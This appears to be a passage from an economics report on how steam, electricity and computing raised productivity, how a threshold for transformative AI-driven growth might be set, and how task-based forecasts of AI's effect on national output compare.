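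David tried to isolate the effect of electric motors. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his 1990 paper, manufacturing TFP growth rose by about 5 percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and he could link about half of this rise to the installation of the motors. Manufacturing made up about a quarter of the economy, so his estimate implies a contribution of roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to national growth.

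Later estimates are much smaller. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, compiled new accounts for 38 American industries. Like David, they checked whether industries that installed motors faster also had larger increases in TFP growth. Those industries did in the 1920s, but the effect was weaker than David's. Spillovers from electric motors added 0.16 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the private economy, and the electrical industries' own TFP growth added another 0.07. The combined 0.23 points was 14 percent of total TFP growth in 1919–29.

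This figure is not directly comparable with the one for steam, because it leaves out capital deepening. Bakker and colleagues estimate that capital deepening of every kind contributed only about 0.3 points a year between 1899 and 1941. Including electrical equipment would probably bring electricity's total to around half a point, or more if motors often replaced other machinery. The estimate of spillovers is also uncertain, as Bakker and colleagues acknowledge, because economists have no agreed way to measure them. The comparison between industries could overstate the effect of motors if firms that were already improving quickly bought more of them, but it could also understate the effect because it misses any benefit that all industries shared equally.

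The economic historian Alexander Field raises a different problem for the electrical explanation. He argues that TFP grew faster in the 1930s than in any other decade of the century, although factories had mostly electrified by then. Bakker and colleagues reject his ranking. After adjusting properly for workers' rising education, they put TFP growth in 1929–41 at 1.86 percent a year, below the 1.98 percent of 1948–60 and the 2.21 percent of 1960–73. That is still faster than the 1.63 percent of the 1920s, but they find no spillovers from electric motors in the 1930s, so the redesign of factories around unit drive was not the main source of that decade's growth.

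From 1899 to 1941, wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming contributed most to TFP growth. Bakker and colleagues credit an educated workforce, growing spending on research, and competition that drove inefficient firms out of business. Electricity helped many industries, but the evidence does not support attributing the whole 1920s boom to it. Likewise, crediting AI with all the growth during an AI boom could overstate its effect several times over.

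### Solow's paradox and the computer boom

Intel introduced the microprocessor around 1970, and American companies spent heavily on computers over the next two decades, but productivity growth stayed slow. In a 1987 book review, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox.

Oliner and Sichel's later estimates, which Crafts reproduces, make it look less paradoxical. They cover the American nonfarm business sector.

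| Contribution (points a year) | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing IT (TFP growth in the IT industry) | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Investing in IT (capital deepening) | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Investing in other capital | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| TFP growth elsewhere, including gains from using IT | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

IT contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1974–90, which was half of the total and nearly twice steam's peak contribution. Growth was slow because other sources contributed so little. IT equipment earned 3.3 percent of national income in that period, a share that steam engines and railways together did not reach until 1850–70. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from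 computers so soon.

Growth of output per hour then rose by 0.89 percentage points between 1991–95 and 1996–2001. IT investment contributed 0.56 points more than before and IT production 0.36 points more. Their estimated total, 0.92 points, is slightly more than the entire acceleration.

IT production had a large effect despite its small size because its productivity was growing very fast. It made up only 2.5 percent of the sector's output in 1996–2001, so its contribution of 0.77 points implies TFP growth of about 31 percent a year. These rates depend on how statisticians treat quality. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in performance, so a machine that is twice as fast at the same price counts as a large price cut. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raises the contributions of both IT investment and IT production by a little under 0.1 points a year. That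 is too little to change the comparison with steam.

It is less clear how much companies gained from using IT, beyond the ordinary return on the equipment. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, TFP growth outside the IT industry fell slightly during the boom. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh reached a somewhat different result in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008), which covers the whole private economy and compares the boom with a longer earlier period. They estimate that growth in output per hour rose from 1.49 percent a year in 1973–95 to 2.70 percent in 1995–2000. Investment in IT added 0.61 percentage points to the rise, IT production added 0.33, and TFP growth in other industries added 0.28.

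In their figures for 2000–06, growth hardly slowed, at 2.50 percent a year, even though the contribution of IT investment fell from 1.01 to 0.58 percentage points and that of IT production from 0.58 to 0.38. The contribution of TFP growth in the rest of the economy rose from 0.42 to 0.54 points. This fits the idea that firms bought computers first and took several more years to reorganise around them. It does not prove it, because TFP growth in the rest of the economy has other sources too, and firms that had cut staff in the 2001 recession may have been working their remaining employees harder.

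### Greenspan's judgement

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had to decide whether productivity growth had risen without waiting for the statistics to show it. In 1996 official figures still showed productivity growing at around 1 percent a year. Unemployment had fallen below 5.5 percent, a level at which many of his colleagues expected wages and prices to start rising faster, and several wanted to raise interest rates.

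Greenspan doubted the official productivity figures because they did not fit what companies reported about wages, prices and profits. The labour cost of a unit of output grows at roughly the rate of pay growth minus the rate of productivity growth. If pay rises by 3.5 percent a year and productivity by 1 percent, each unit costs about 2.5 percent more in labour. If companies raise their prices by only 2 percent, their profit margins should shrink. But in the mid-1990s margins were widening, so either companies had found some other large saving or output per hour was rising faster than the statistics showed.

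He also asked Federal Reserve economists to break the figures down by industry. Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman found that official data showed productivity falling for years in many service industries, despite heavy spending on computers. This was hard to believe and suggested that the statistics were missing some output.

The Federal Reserve raised rates only once in 1997, by a quarter of a percentage point. Unemployment fell to about 4 percent by 2000 without a large rise in underlying inflation. Later data revisions, and statistical tests that only became possible several years afterwards, confirmed that productivity growth had risen, as Greenspan had believed. But low inflation was weaker evidence for his view than it seemed, because cheaper imports and slower growth in the cost of employees' health insurance were also holding prices down. Greenspan did not treat faster productivity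 growth as a permanent reason for low rates. By 1999 he argued that it had also pushed up share prices and spending, and the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent over the following year.

His reasoning could be useful again in an AI boom, because wages, prices and profits offer a partial check on the productivity figures. The check works less well when companies' costs change for other reasons, such as new tariffs or a swing in energy prices.

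### Why the computer boom ended

David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2013 that IT had contributed about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 but about 0.6 points in 2004–12, slightly less than before the boom. All three sources of IT growth had weakened, though not at the same time.

Investment fell first. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they needed. Several competing firms built networks on the same routes, while better equipment kept increasing the data each fibre could carry. Only about 10 percent of the long-distance fibre in Europe and North America was carrying signals by late 2002, according to an industry estimate that Baily and colleagues cite. They consider the overbuilding a major cause of the 2001 downturn.

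Progress in chips also became harder. Until 2003, manufacturers cut the width and length of a chip's components by about 30 percent roughly every two years. This halved the area of each component, so about twice as many fitted into the same space. After 2003, components shrank much more slowly. Smaller components had also stopped using proportionately less power, so densely packed chips ran hot and needed expensive cooling. These problems probably contributed to the collapse of TFP growth in the computer and electronics industry.

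The gains from using IT lasted longest, but the large retail chains had finished much of their reorganisation by the mid-2000s. The boom therefore looks like a large one-off rise in the level of productivity, spread over about ten years and helped by a period of unusually fast progress in chips.

### The three technologies compared

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (United States) | Computing (United States) |
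|---|---|---|---|
| Key invention | Watt's engine, 1769 | Central power stations, early 1880s | Microprocessor, about 1970 |
| Adoption | Level with water power after about 60 years, 90% of power after 100 | Half of factory power after nearly 40 years, almost 80% by 1929 | Share of income earned by IT capital rose from 3.3% in 1974–90 to 6.3% in 1996–2001 |
| Peak contribution (points a year) | 0.38 | 0.23 from TFP alone, perhaps 0.5 with capital deepening | 1.8 |
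| Period of the peak | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001 |
| How long it lasted | 0.2 or more for 80 years | About ten years in manufacturing | About 1.5 for nine years |

The delays in the table shrink partly because of the starting points chosen. Computing looks much quicker than steam when the delay is measured from the microprocessor, which came about 25 years before the boom. Baily and colleagues start from the transistor and the early computers of the late 1940s, which gives a delay of about 50 years. An analyst can similarly change AI's expected delay by starting from the first neural networks, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

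A technology's total effect also depends on how long its contribution lasts. Computing made the largest annual contribution, 1.5 percentage points, but only for nine years, which raised American output per hour by about 14 percent. Steam added much less each year but kept contributing for decades. It added 0.2 points a year for 20 years, 0.38 for another 20 and 0.21 for 40, which raised British output per worker by about 22 percent between 1830 and 1910.

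Growth may also come in more than one wave. In *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013), Chad Syverson compared American labour productivity between 1890 and 1940, when electricity and the internal combustion engine were spreading, with the years after 1970. In both eras productivity growth was slow for about 25 years, sped up for about ten, and then slowed again. In the earlier era it sped up again in the 1930s. The comparison showed that a slowdown need not mean a technology is exhausted, though Syverson did not predict that computers would bring a second acceleration.

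The electrical era is, however, a fairly weak precedent for AI. It is only one case, and its second acceleration began in the depths of the Depression, so much of that growth was recovery. If AI now brings a second wave of growth from computing, it will also have come after a longer pause. Productivity growth stayed low for about 15 years between the computer boom and the pandemic, whereas the pause in the electrical era lasted about eight years, from the mid-1920s to the early 1930s.

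### What carries over to AI

The need to reorganise is the strongest parallel. IMF (2025) notes that steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computers required companies to change how they ran their administration. Earlier forms of AI followed the same pattern. Baily and colleagues point out that Amazon was using machine learning to forecast demand in 2009 and Google was using it to improve search results by 2011, but other kinds of company only began to adopt it widely in about 2018. The internet companies had built their businesses around software and data from the start, so they had much less to reorganise.

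Individuals have taken up generative AI far more quickly than factories took up electric motors. In a 2024 survey, nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used it. But in mid-2025, about 9 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used any kind of AI to produce goods or services. The two surveys used different questions, and managers may not know what their staff are using. The gap also suggests, however, that many people were using AI to do their existing tasks faster without any change in how their firms were organised, much as the first factory owners to buy electric motors attached them to the old shafts.

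Some of the reasons for the earlier delays apply less to AI. A company can give its staff access to an AI system without rebuilding its premises, and most of its workers already have computers. The technology is also getting cheaper much faster than steam power did. A unit of computing power on a mid-priced graphics chip cost $1,163 in 2007 and $20 in 2024, a fall of more than 20 percent a year, while the cost of steam power fell by about 2 percent a year between 1830 and 1910. The owner of the old plant in the factory example waited until falling costs made rebuilding worthwhile, and companies should reach that point sooner with AI.

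But a company's old systems can be as hard to replace as its buildings. Its records may be scattered across incompatible databases, and its rules may require a person to approve each decision. Hospitals often cannot justify AI on financial grounds alone, according to research that Baily and colleagues cite, and radiologists in one study had trouble judging how far to trust its diagnoses. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) recommends asking whether firms can add AI to their existing processes or need to redesign them, and how much their current knowledge depends on the old methods. He also describes how farmers in the wheat-growing states adopted tractors in the 1920s, while tractors took another two decades to become common where farmers grew corn, because early models suited only a few jobs. An AI system that works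 well for programmers may likewise need more development before it is equally useful to nurses or builders.

The American economy may also gain less from producing AI hardware than it did from producing computers. IT production contributed 0.77 points a year at the height of the boom, when American factories made far more of the world's chips. Much of the manufacturing has since moved to Asia, and its productivity gains now count towards growth there. Investment in AI equipment could still make a large contribution. If the equipment earned 1 percent of national income and grew by 40 percent a year relative to hours worked, capital deepening would add 0.4 points a year. That contribution would shrink if investment slowed, as it did after the telecommunications boom and after Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. Baily and colleagues see the same danger in the current data centre boom, because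 builders have to guess both future demand and how much computing each user will need.

Even a large contribution might not raise growth above its recent rate. IT contributed half of American productivity growth in 1974–90, and growth was still slow. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to make growth faster than it would otherwise be, but they warn that if the gains from earlier machine learning and other IT are fading, generative AI would have to offset that loss before growth could rise. If the contribution from older IT fell from 0.6 points a year to 0.2, for example, an AI contribution of 0.4 points would leave growth unchanged, although without AI it would have fallen by 0.4 points. Anyone using growth in the 2010s as a baseline would be assuming that the older gains had continued, and so would find no effect from AI.

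AI could differ most from electricity and computing by speeding up research itself. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered less for its immediate productivity gains than for "the 'invention of a new method of invention'", which made technology advance faster in the long run. He thinks AI could have a similar effect. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI can help researchers fill gaps in imperfect images and data, analyse large bodies of text, simulate experiments that would otherwise need a laboratory, and write up their results. They find that scientists' share of requests to Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, was about seven times their share of employment. By late 2024, about 60 public companies a quarter were mentioning AI in connection with research during calls with investors.

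That evidence shows that researchers were using AI, but not how much more they discovered as a result. Only 0.9 percent of requests to Claude concerned tasks that Baily and colleagues class as scientific discovery. Early versions of their paper also cited a study that appeared to show AI greatly speeding up the discovery of new materials, but they removed it after the study author's university questioned whether it was genuine. AI research systems have improved a great deal since then, so the early figures probably understate what AI now contributes to science. They are still a poor guide to national productivity, because companies have to turn a discovery into a product and other companies have to adopt it.

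American TFP has been growing by about 0.6 percent a year. If all of that growth came from research, and AI made research 50 percent more productive, TFP growth would rise to 0.9 percent. With capital's share of income at 0.4, the extra 0.3 points would add roughly half a point to annual labour productivity growth once investment had adjusted (0.3 divided by 0.6). This gain would add to any savings from using AI in offices and factories, but would come later. It would last only as long as AI kept improving research fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If AI improved research only once, growth would gradually return to its old rate, though productivity would remain higher than it would otherwise have been, as it did after the light bulb.

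## Setting the threshold for a transformational shock

An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make a country much richer over a generation, but few people would call it a transformation. No official or agreed threshold exists, and people use the word "transformative" for anything from a doubling of the growth rate to a tenfold increase. Forecasts also vary widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years, with others who think world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year.

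A usable threshold must specify the measure, the size of the rise, how long the rise must last, and the baseline. Leaving any of these open lets people declare success or failure after the fact. One year of 3 percent growth is not unusual, but ten such years would match the best decades since the war. "Twice the usual rate" means 3 percent a year if the baseline is the 2010s, and 4.4 percent if it is the post-war average. The same invention can also have quite different effects on world output, American output per hour and TFP.

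### What people have meant by "transformative"

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed version, AI would qualify if, for example, it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without human help and at about the cost of employing people. AI could pass this test of its abilities years before firms had reorganised enough for productivity to rise.

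Karnofsky's comparison gives no growth rate, but one can be derived from it in at least two ways. According to *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Global Priorities Institute, 2021), a survey of economic models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to somewhat over 2 percent a year. Adding two points to a rate of 1.5 percent would give about 3.5 percent, while multiplying the rate, as the Industrial Revolution did, would give a far higher figure. Perhaps unsurprisingly, most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, according to Muehlhauser in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*.

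Productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution would look unimpressive in any single decade. British output per worker grew by only a little over 1 percent a year in the mid-nineteenth century, more slowly than American output per hour in the 2010s. It was a revolution because growth rose from almost nothing and then continued.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, took the multiplying approach in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product (the combined output of all countries), about ten times the usual rate. On very rough estimates, world growth has risen tenfold twice before, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year over thousands of years, and then to 3 percent over a few hundred. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Economists have generally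 been more sceptical. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in GDP per head would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, though they were not prompted to consider advanced AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a lower threshold and use a more familiar measure in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). They define transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. The range keeps some of the caution of an earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, in which they warned that no single indicator was likely to have a sharp boundary and recommended watching many together.

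Some definitions are looser. Trammell and Korinek mention a 2016 forecast in which the consulting firm Accenture called a doubling of growth rates in developed countries transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives electricity and the internal combustion engine as examples of transformative technologies, although electricity probably added only about half a percentage point a year to American growth at its peak.

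Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, does not expect American labour productivity to grow by the 10 percent a year that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. His preferred forecast is that growth will rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). That would be very good news for wages and public debt, but it would meet only the loosest of the definitions above.

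### From TFP to output per hour

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition concerns TFP, so it needs converting before anyone can compare it with the headline productivity figure. In the long run, output per hour grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. American TFP in the private nonfarm sector grew by about 0.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2023. With a capital share of 0.4, labour's share is 0.6, and

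usual growth of output per hour = 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.3 percent a year

with TFP growth tripled = 2.4 / 0.6 = 4.0 percent a year

with TFP growth quintupled = 4.0 / 0.6 = 6.7 percent a year

A more educated workforce would add a few tenths of a percentage point to each rate. With a capital share of one third instead of 0.4, the range for transformative AI would be 3.6 to 6.0 percent.

Growth would be slower until investment caught up. If TFP growth tripled while capital per hour kept growing at 1.3 percent a year, output per hour would at first grow by 2.4 + 0.4 × 1.3, or about 2.9 percent a year. Productivity growth in an economy that met the definition could therefore resemble that of the computer boom for several years.

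The choice of historical average matters more than any of this.

| Period used for the TFP average | TFP growth (% a year) | Output per hour at the usual rate | With TFP growth tripled | With TFP growth quintupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–23 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1987–2023 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 1948–2023 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

If the historical average covers only the slow years since 2004, the threshold for transformative growth is 3 percent a year, a rate the United States has reached before. An economist who used the two decades before 1995 as the average would have had to call the computer boom transformative, because TFP growth of 1.7 percent a year in 1995–2004 was more than three times the 0.5 percent of those decades. Using the whole period since 1948 raises the threshold to 6 percent. The average since 1987 is a reasonable compromise because it includes the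 computer boom and the slower years on both sides of it.

A multiple of the starting growth rate is generally an unreliable threshold, because lower rates are easier to multiply. TFP in Britain grew by 0.4 percent a year before the First World War. Tripling that would have given 1.2 percent, which would not seem remarkable now.

### A graded scale

The thresholds are much easier to compare when expressed as rates of growth in output per hour. The scale below uses average growth over ten years in the American nonfarm business sector. Its baseline of 1.5 percent a year matches the official rate for the 2007–19 business cycle quoted in investingLive's *Unit labor costs for Q4*.

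| Grade | Output per hour (% a year) | Time to double | Output per hour after ten years, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5 | 47 years | – |
| Return to the post-war average | 2.2 | 32 years | 7% higher |
| A gain the size of the IT boom | 2.9 | 24 years | 15% higher |
| Beyond any frontier record | 3.5 | 20 years | 22% higher |
| Three to five times usual TFP growth | 4.0 to 6.7 | 18 to 11 years | 28% to 65% higher |
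| Explosive growth | 30 | 2.6 years | 12 times as high |

The 3.5 percent rate is slightly above the 3.3 percent that the wider American business sector reached in both 1948–73 and 1995–2004. It leaves out the recovery from the Depression, when growth reached 5 percent a year. If an AI boom began in a deep slump, it would be fairer to measure growth from the peak before the slump.

Davidson's 30 percent refers to growth in total world output, not output per hour, but at such rates the difference hardly matters. If hours worked worldwide rose by 1 percent a year, output per hour would grow by about 29 percent. If AI were replacing workers in large numbers, output per hour would grow faster than output.

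Some serious scenarios fall between 6.7 and 30 percent. One is the 10 percent a year that Furman dismisses. Another is probably the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. Furman himself forecasts 2.5 percent, which is between the post-war average and the rate during the IT boom, and would leave output per hour 10 percent above the baseline after ten years.

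The best candidate for a single threshold between a transformational shock and an ordinary boom is labour productivity growth of 3.5 percent a year for ten years. Growth of 2.9 percent would mean that AI had raised productivity about as much as computers did, which would be a large gain, but one with a precedent. No frontier economy has sustained growth above 3.5 percent for a decade without starting from a slump. The threshold is still a judgement, and someone who reserves "transformational" for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could reasonably set it much higher. Observers can form a view before the decade is over, although a small rise takes far longer to confirm than a large one.

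### Four hard cases

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that real GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015. Multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries, so profits they earned elsewhere began to count as Irish output. Very little had changed in Irish workplaces. If hours worked rose by 3 percent, output per hour rose by nearly 23 percent in one year, which is not far from Davidson's explosive growth.

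Averaging over ten years only partly solves this problem. One year of 23 percent growth and nine years of 1.5 percent give an average of 3.4 percent a year, just below the proposed threshold. A simple safeguard is to leave out the fastest year and average the others, which here gives 1.5 percent. Ireland's statisticians have a more thorough remedy, a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion. The problem could easily return with AI, because software and patents make up much of an AI company's value and are easy to move between subsidiaries. A sudden jump in a small country with low company taxes would therefore be poor evidence of transformation.

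Japan is a more difficult case, because its fast growth was real and lasted. Output per hour grew by roughly 7 or 8 percent a year from the early 1950s to the early 1970s, and no single year accounts for it. On speed and duration alone, post-war Japan meets even the strictest reading of three to five times usual TFP growth. But much of this was catch-up growth, so the scale should apply only to economies at or near the frontier. The scale could then miss an enormous global effect if AI mainly helped poorer countries copy richer ones while American growth stayed at 2 percent.

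Any grade on the scale could come from a one-off gain. Spread over a decade, a 10 percent gain would look exactly like Furman's forecast while it lasted, a 15 percent gain would match the IT boom, and a 22 percent gain would exceed the frontier record. Trammell and Korinek distinguish a permanent rise in the growth rate from continuous acceleration, in which the rate keeps rising, but in the first few years a large one-off gain could look like either. The scale therefore measures how much changed in a decade, and only a second decade could show whether the faster growth was permanent.

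Output per hour can also rise because the least productive workers lose their jobs. Suppose 80 of an economy's 100 workers produce $50 an hour and the other 20 produce $20, for an average of $44. If employers dismiss the 20, the average rises to $50, an increase of almost 14 percent, although total output falls by 9 percent and no one produces more than before. Spread over ten years, the change would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, nearly as much as the IT boom.

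But falling hours can also be a sign of transformation. If AI takes over part of the work and output keeps growing, the rise in output per hour is real, and it is what many people mean by automation. A good threshold would therefore also require output to grow at least as fast as before. American output grew by 2.5 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, while hours grew by 0.4 percent a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), so shrinking hours do not explain the recent productivity gains.

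### A bet on the 2020s

Few economists have set a criterion before seeing the figures. Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Robert Gordon, who doubts that new technology can match the great inventions of the past, did so in a public bet on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in the US private nonfarm business sector grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029; otherwise, Gordon wins. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace, in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), that he considers it "more of a reputational bet".

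Gordon said that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60 percent for him to lose. He accepted that the pandemic would help a little by pushing firms to digitise sooner (Wladawsky-Berger, 2021, *The Coming Productivity Growth*). Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and speed up discovery, but warned that productivity might dip first while firms spent time and money reorganising. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners, gives both sides' reasoning. The required rise may have been smaller, since Syverson (2026) puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent.

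Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the bet. Productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year between the fourth quarter of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). That period starts one quarter earlier than the bet, which should make little difference. The latest figures also favour him. In December 2026 the bureau raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an annualised 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, and the four-quarter rate was 2.4 percent (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026).

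Ten years of growth at 1.8 percent a year would raise productivity by 19.5 percent, and it has already risen by about 16 percent. To win, Brynjolfsson now needs growth of only about 1 percent a year until the end of 2029, which is well below the pre-AI rate.

The bet is a clear criterion because it specifies the measure, the rate and the dates in advance. The rate is a fixed number, so neither man can later argue about the baseline. But that rate, 1.8 percent, is below the post-war average, so Brynjolfsson could win even if growth did not reach the lowest grade above the baseline. Growth since 2019 has reached that grade but not the next one. Quartz (2026) reported in June 2026 that the official figure, then 2.1 percent a year, matched the average since 1947.

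The terms also don't mention AI. Growth since 2019 has left productivity nearly 5 percent higher than it would have been at 1.5 percent a year. Furman estimated in July 2026 that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total over roughly that period, or about a tenth of the gain. If he is right, most of Brynjolfsson's lead has come from something else. The economist Daniel Rock, who has worked with Brynjolfsson, thinks the machine learning of the 2010s is probably already showing up in the national figures, but he considers generative AI too recent to have had a visible effect.

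### Jobs, pay and welfare

A threshold based on productivity can miss changes that matter a great deal to the people affected. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe research by Manning and Aguirre, who find that 7.2 million American workers are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. These workers make up between 4 and 5 percent of everyone in work, and most have clerical or administrative jobs. If AI took over all their jobs and total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by a little under 5 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add less than half a percentage point a year, lifting productivity growth from 1.5 percent to about 2 percent, which is still below its post-war average.

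Productivity can also rise while people become worse off. In Athey and Morton's model, countries import AI from a few powerful suppliers. Their workers lose jobs to AI, and the suppliers charge enough to keep much of the gain, so a country can end up poorer despite being more productive. Restrepo argues that labour's share of income could eventually approach zero. That share has already fallen somewhat in the United States, whatever the cause. Workers received 53.0 percent of the nonfarm business sector's output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947.

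These are good reasons to measure other things as well, but weaker reasons to change the productivity threshold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat welfare as the final aim, and their draft lists wages, employment, inequality and labour's share of income as separate indicators alongside productivity. Separate indicators are useful in practice because a single index of "transformation" could give the same score to two economies that need different policies, such as one in which AI displaces many workers and adds little output, and one in which output soars and the owners of AI keep most of it.

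Very large job losses would also be easy to see in productivity growth if the displaced workers stopped working or worked fewer hours. If AI halved the hours worked over ten years and output held steady, output per hour would grow by 7.2 percent a year, above the range for three to five times usual TFP growth. But if most of the displaced workers moved into jobs with low output per hour, the average might barely rise, despite a huge upheaval in how people earned their living. Productivity growth below 3.5 percent therefore does not show that jobs and pay are safe.

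## Predicting national growth from savings on tasks

Daron Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years, a figure he gets by multiplying four numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and found a productivity gain ten times as large as his. Anyone can check the formula by hand and see which inputs make the two forecasts differ.

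### From one task to the whole economy

The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task takes up 5 percent of an economy's spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper to do, TFP rises by 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. Payroll and surgery count equally if the economy spends the same amount on each and the saving is the same. The theorem assumes competitive markets and is accurate only for fairly small savings, because a large one changes how much the economy spends on the task.

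Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem by estimating both the affected spending and the average saving:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to hand to AI × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

A task is exposed if AI could do it or help a worker do it much faster. Some exposed tasks are not worth handing over, because the AI system would cost more than it saved. The last term is there because the experiments measure savings in labour, which is only part of what production costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets Acemoglu's inputs beside those of other forecasters. His were

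0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

This is a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year. Dividing by labour's share of income, 0.6, to allow for the extra investment gives a gain in output per hour of about 0.1 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

or 6.8 percent over ten years. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time shows where the gap comes from.

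| Input changed | From | To | Ratio | TFP gain over ten years after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The first two inputs together account for a factor of 6.5, so most of the disagreement is about how much work AI will do rather than how well it will do it.

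Eloundou and colleagues rated individual tasks and estimated exposure to AI at about 20 percent, while Pizzinelli and colleagues rated the abilities that jobs require and estimated it at about 60 percent for the United States. Aghion and Bunel used the higher figure, which is defensible. But a wider definition of exposure should include more tasks where AI helps only a little, so the average saving should fall, whereas Aghion and Bunel raised it.

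Their case is stronger on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated what share of visual tasks American firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. Keeping that share fixed for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, as the price of computing has, the share rises to about 50 percent within a decade. If they fall by 50 percent a year, it reaches about 80 percent. The study also covers only vision, and language models may have quite different costs.

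The savings come from three studies published in 2023. Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain for professionals doing writing tasks and a 14 percent gain for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel added a 56 percent gain from a trial with programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the task was too narrow. They also used about 25 percent for the customer service gain, its level after a few months. AI systems have improved a great deal since these studies appeared.

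Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with every input set at its lowest or highest plausible value. Their second method uses past technology booms instead of tasks. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe during the electrical boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom, and they suggest that AI might have a similar effect. This method attributes all of each acceleration to the new technology, which gives too much credit to electricity in particular.

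### Experiments, usage data and the budget office

All these calculations use a fixed saving per task. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how the saving grows as AI models improve. He randomly assigned each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 percent.

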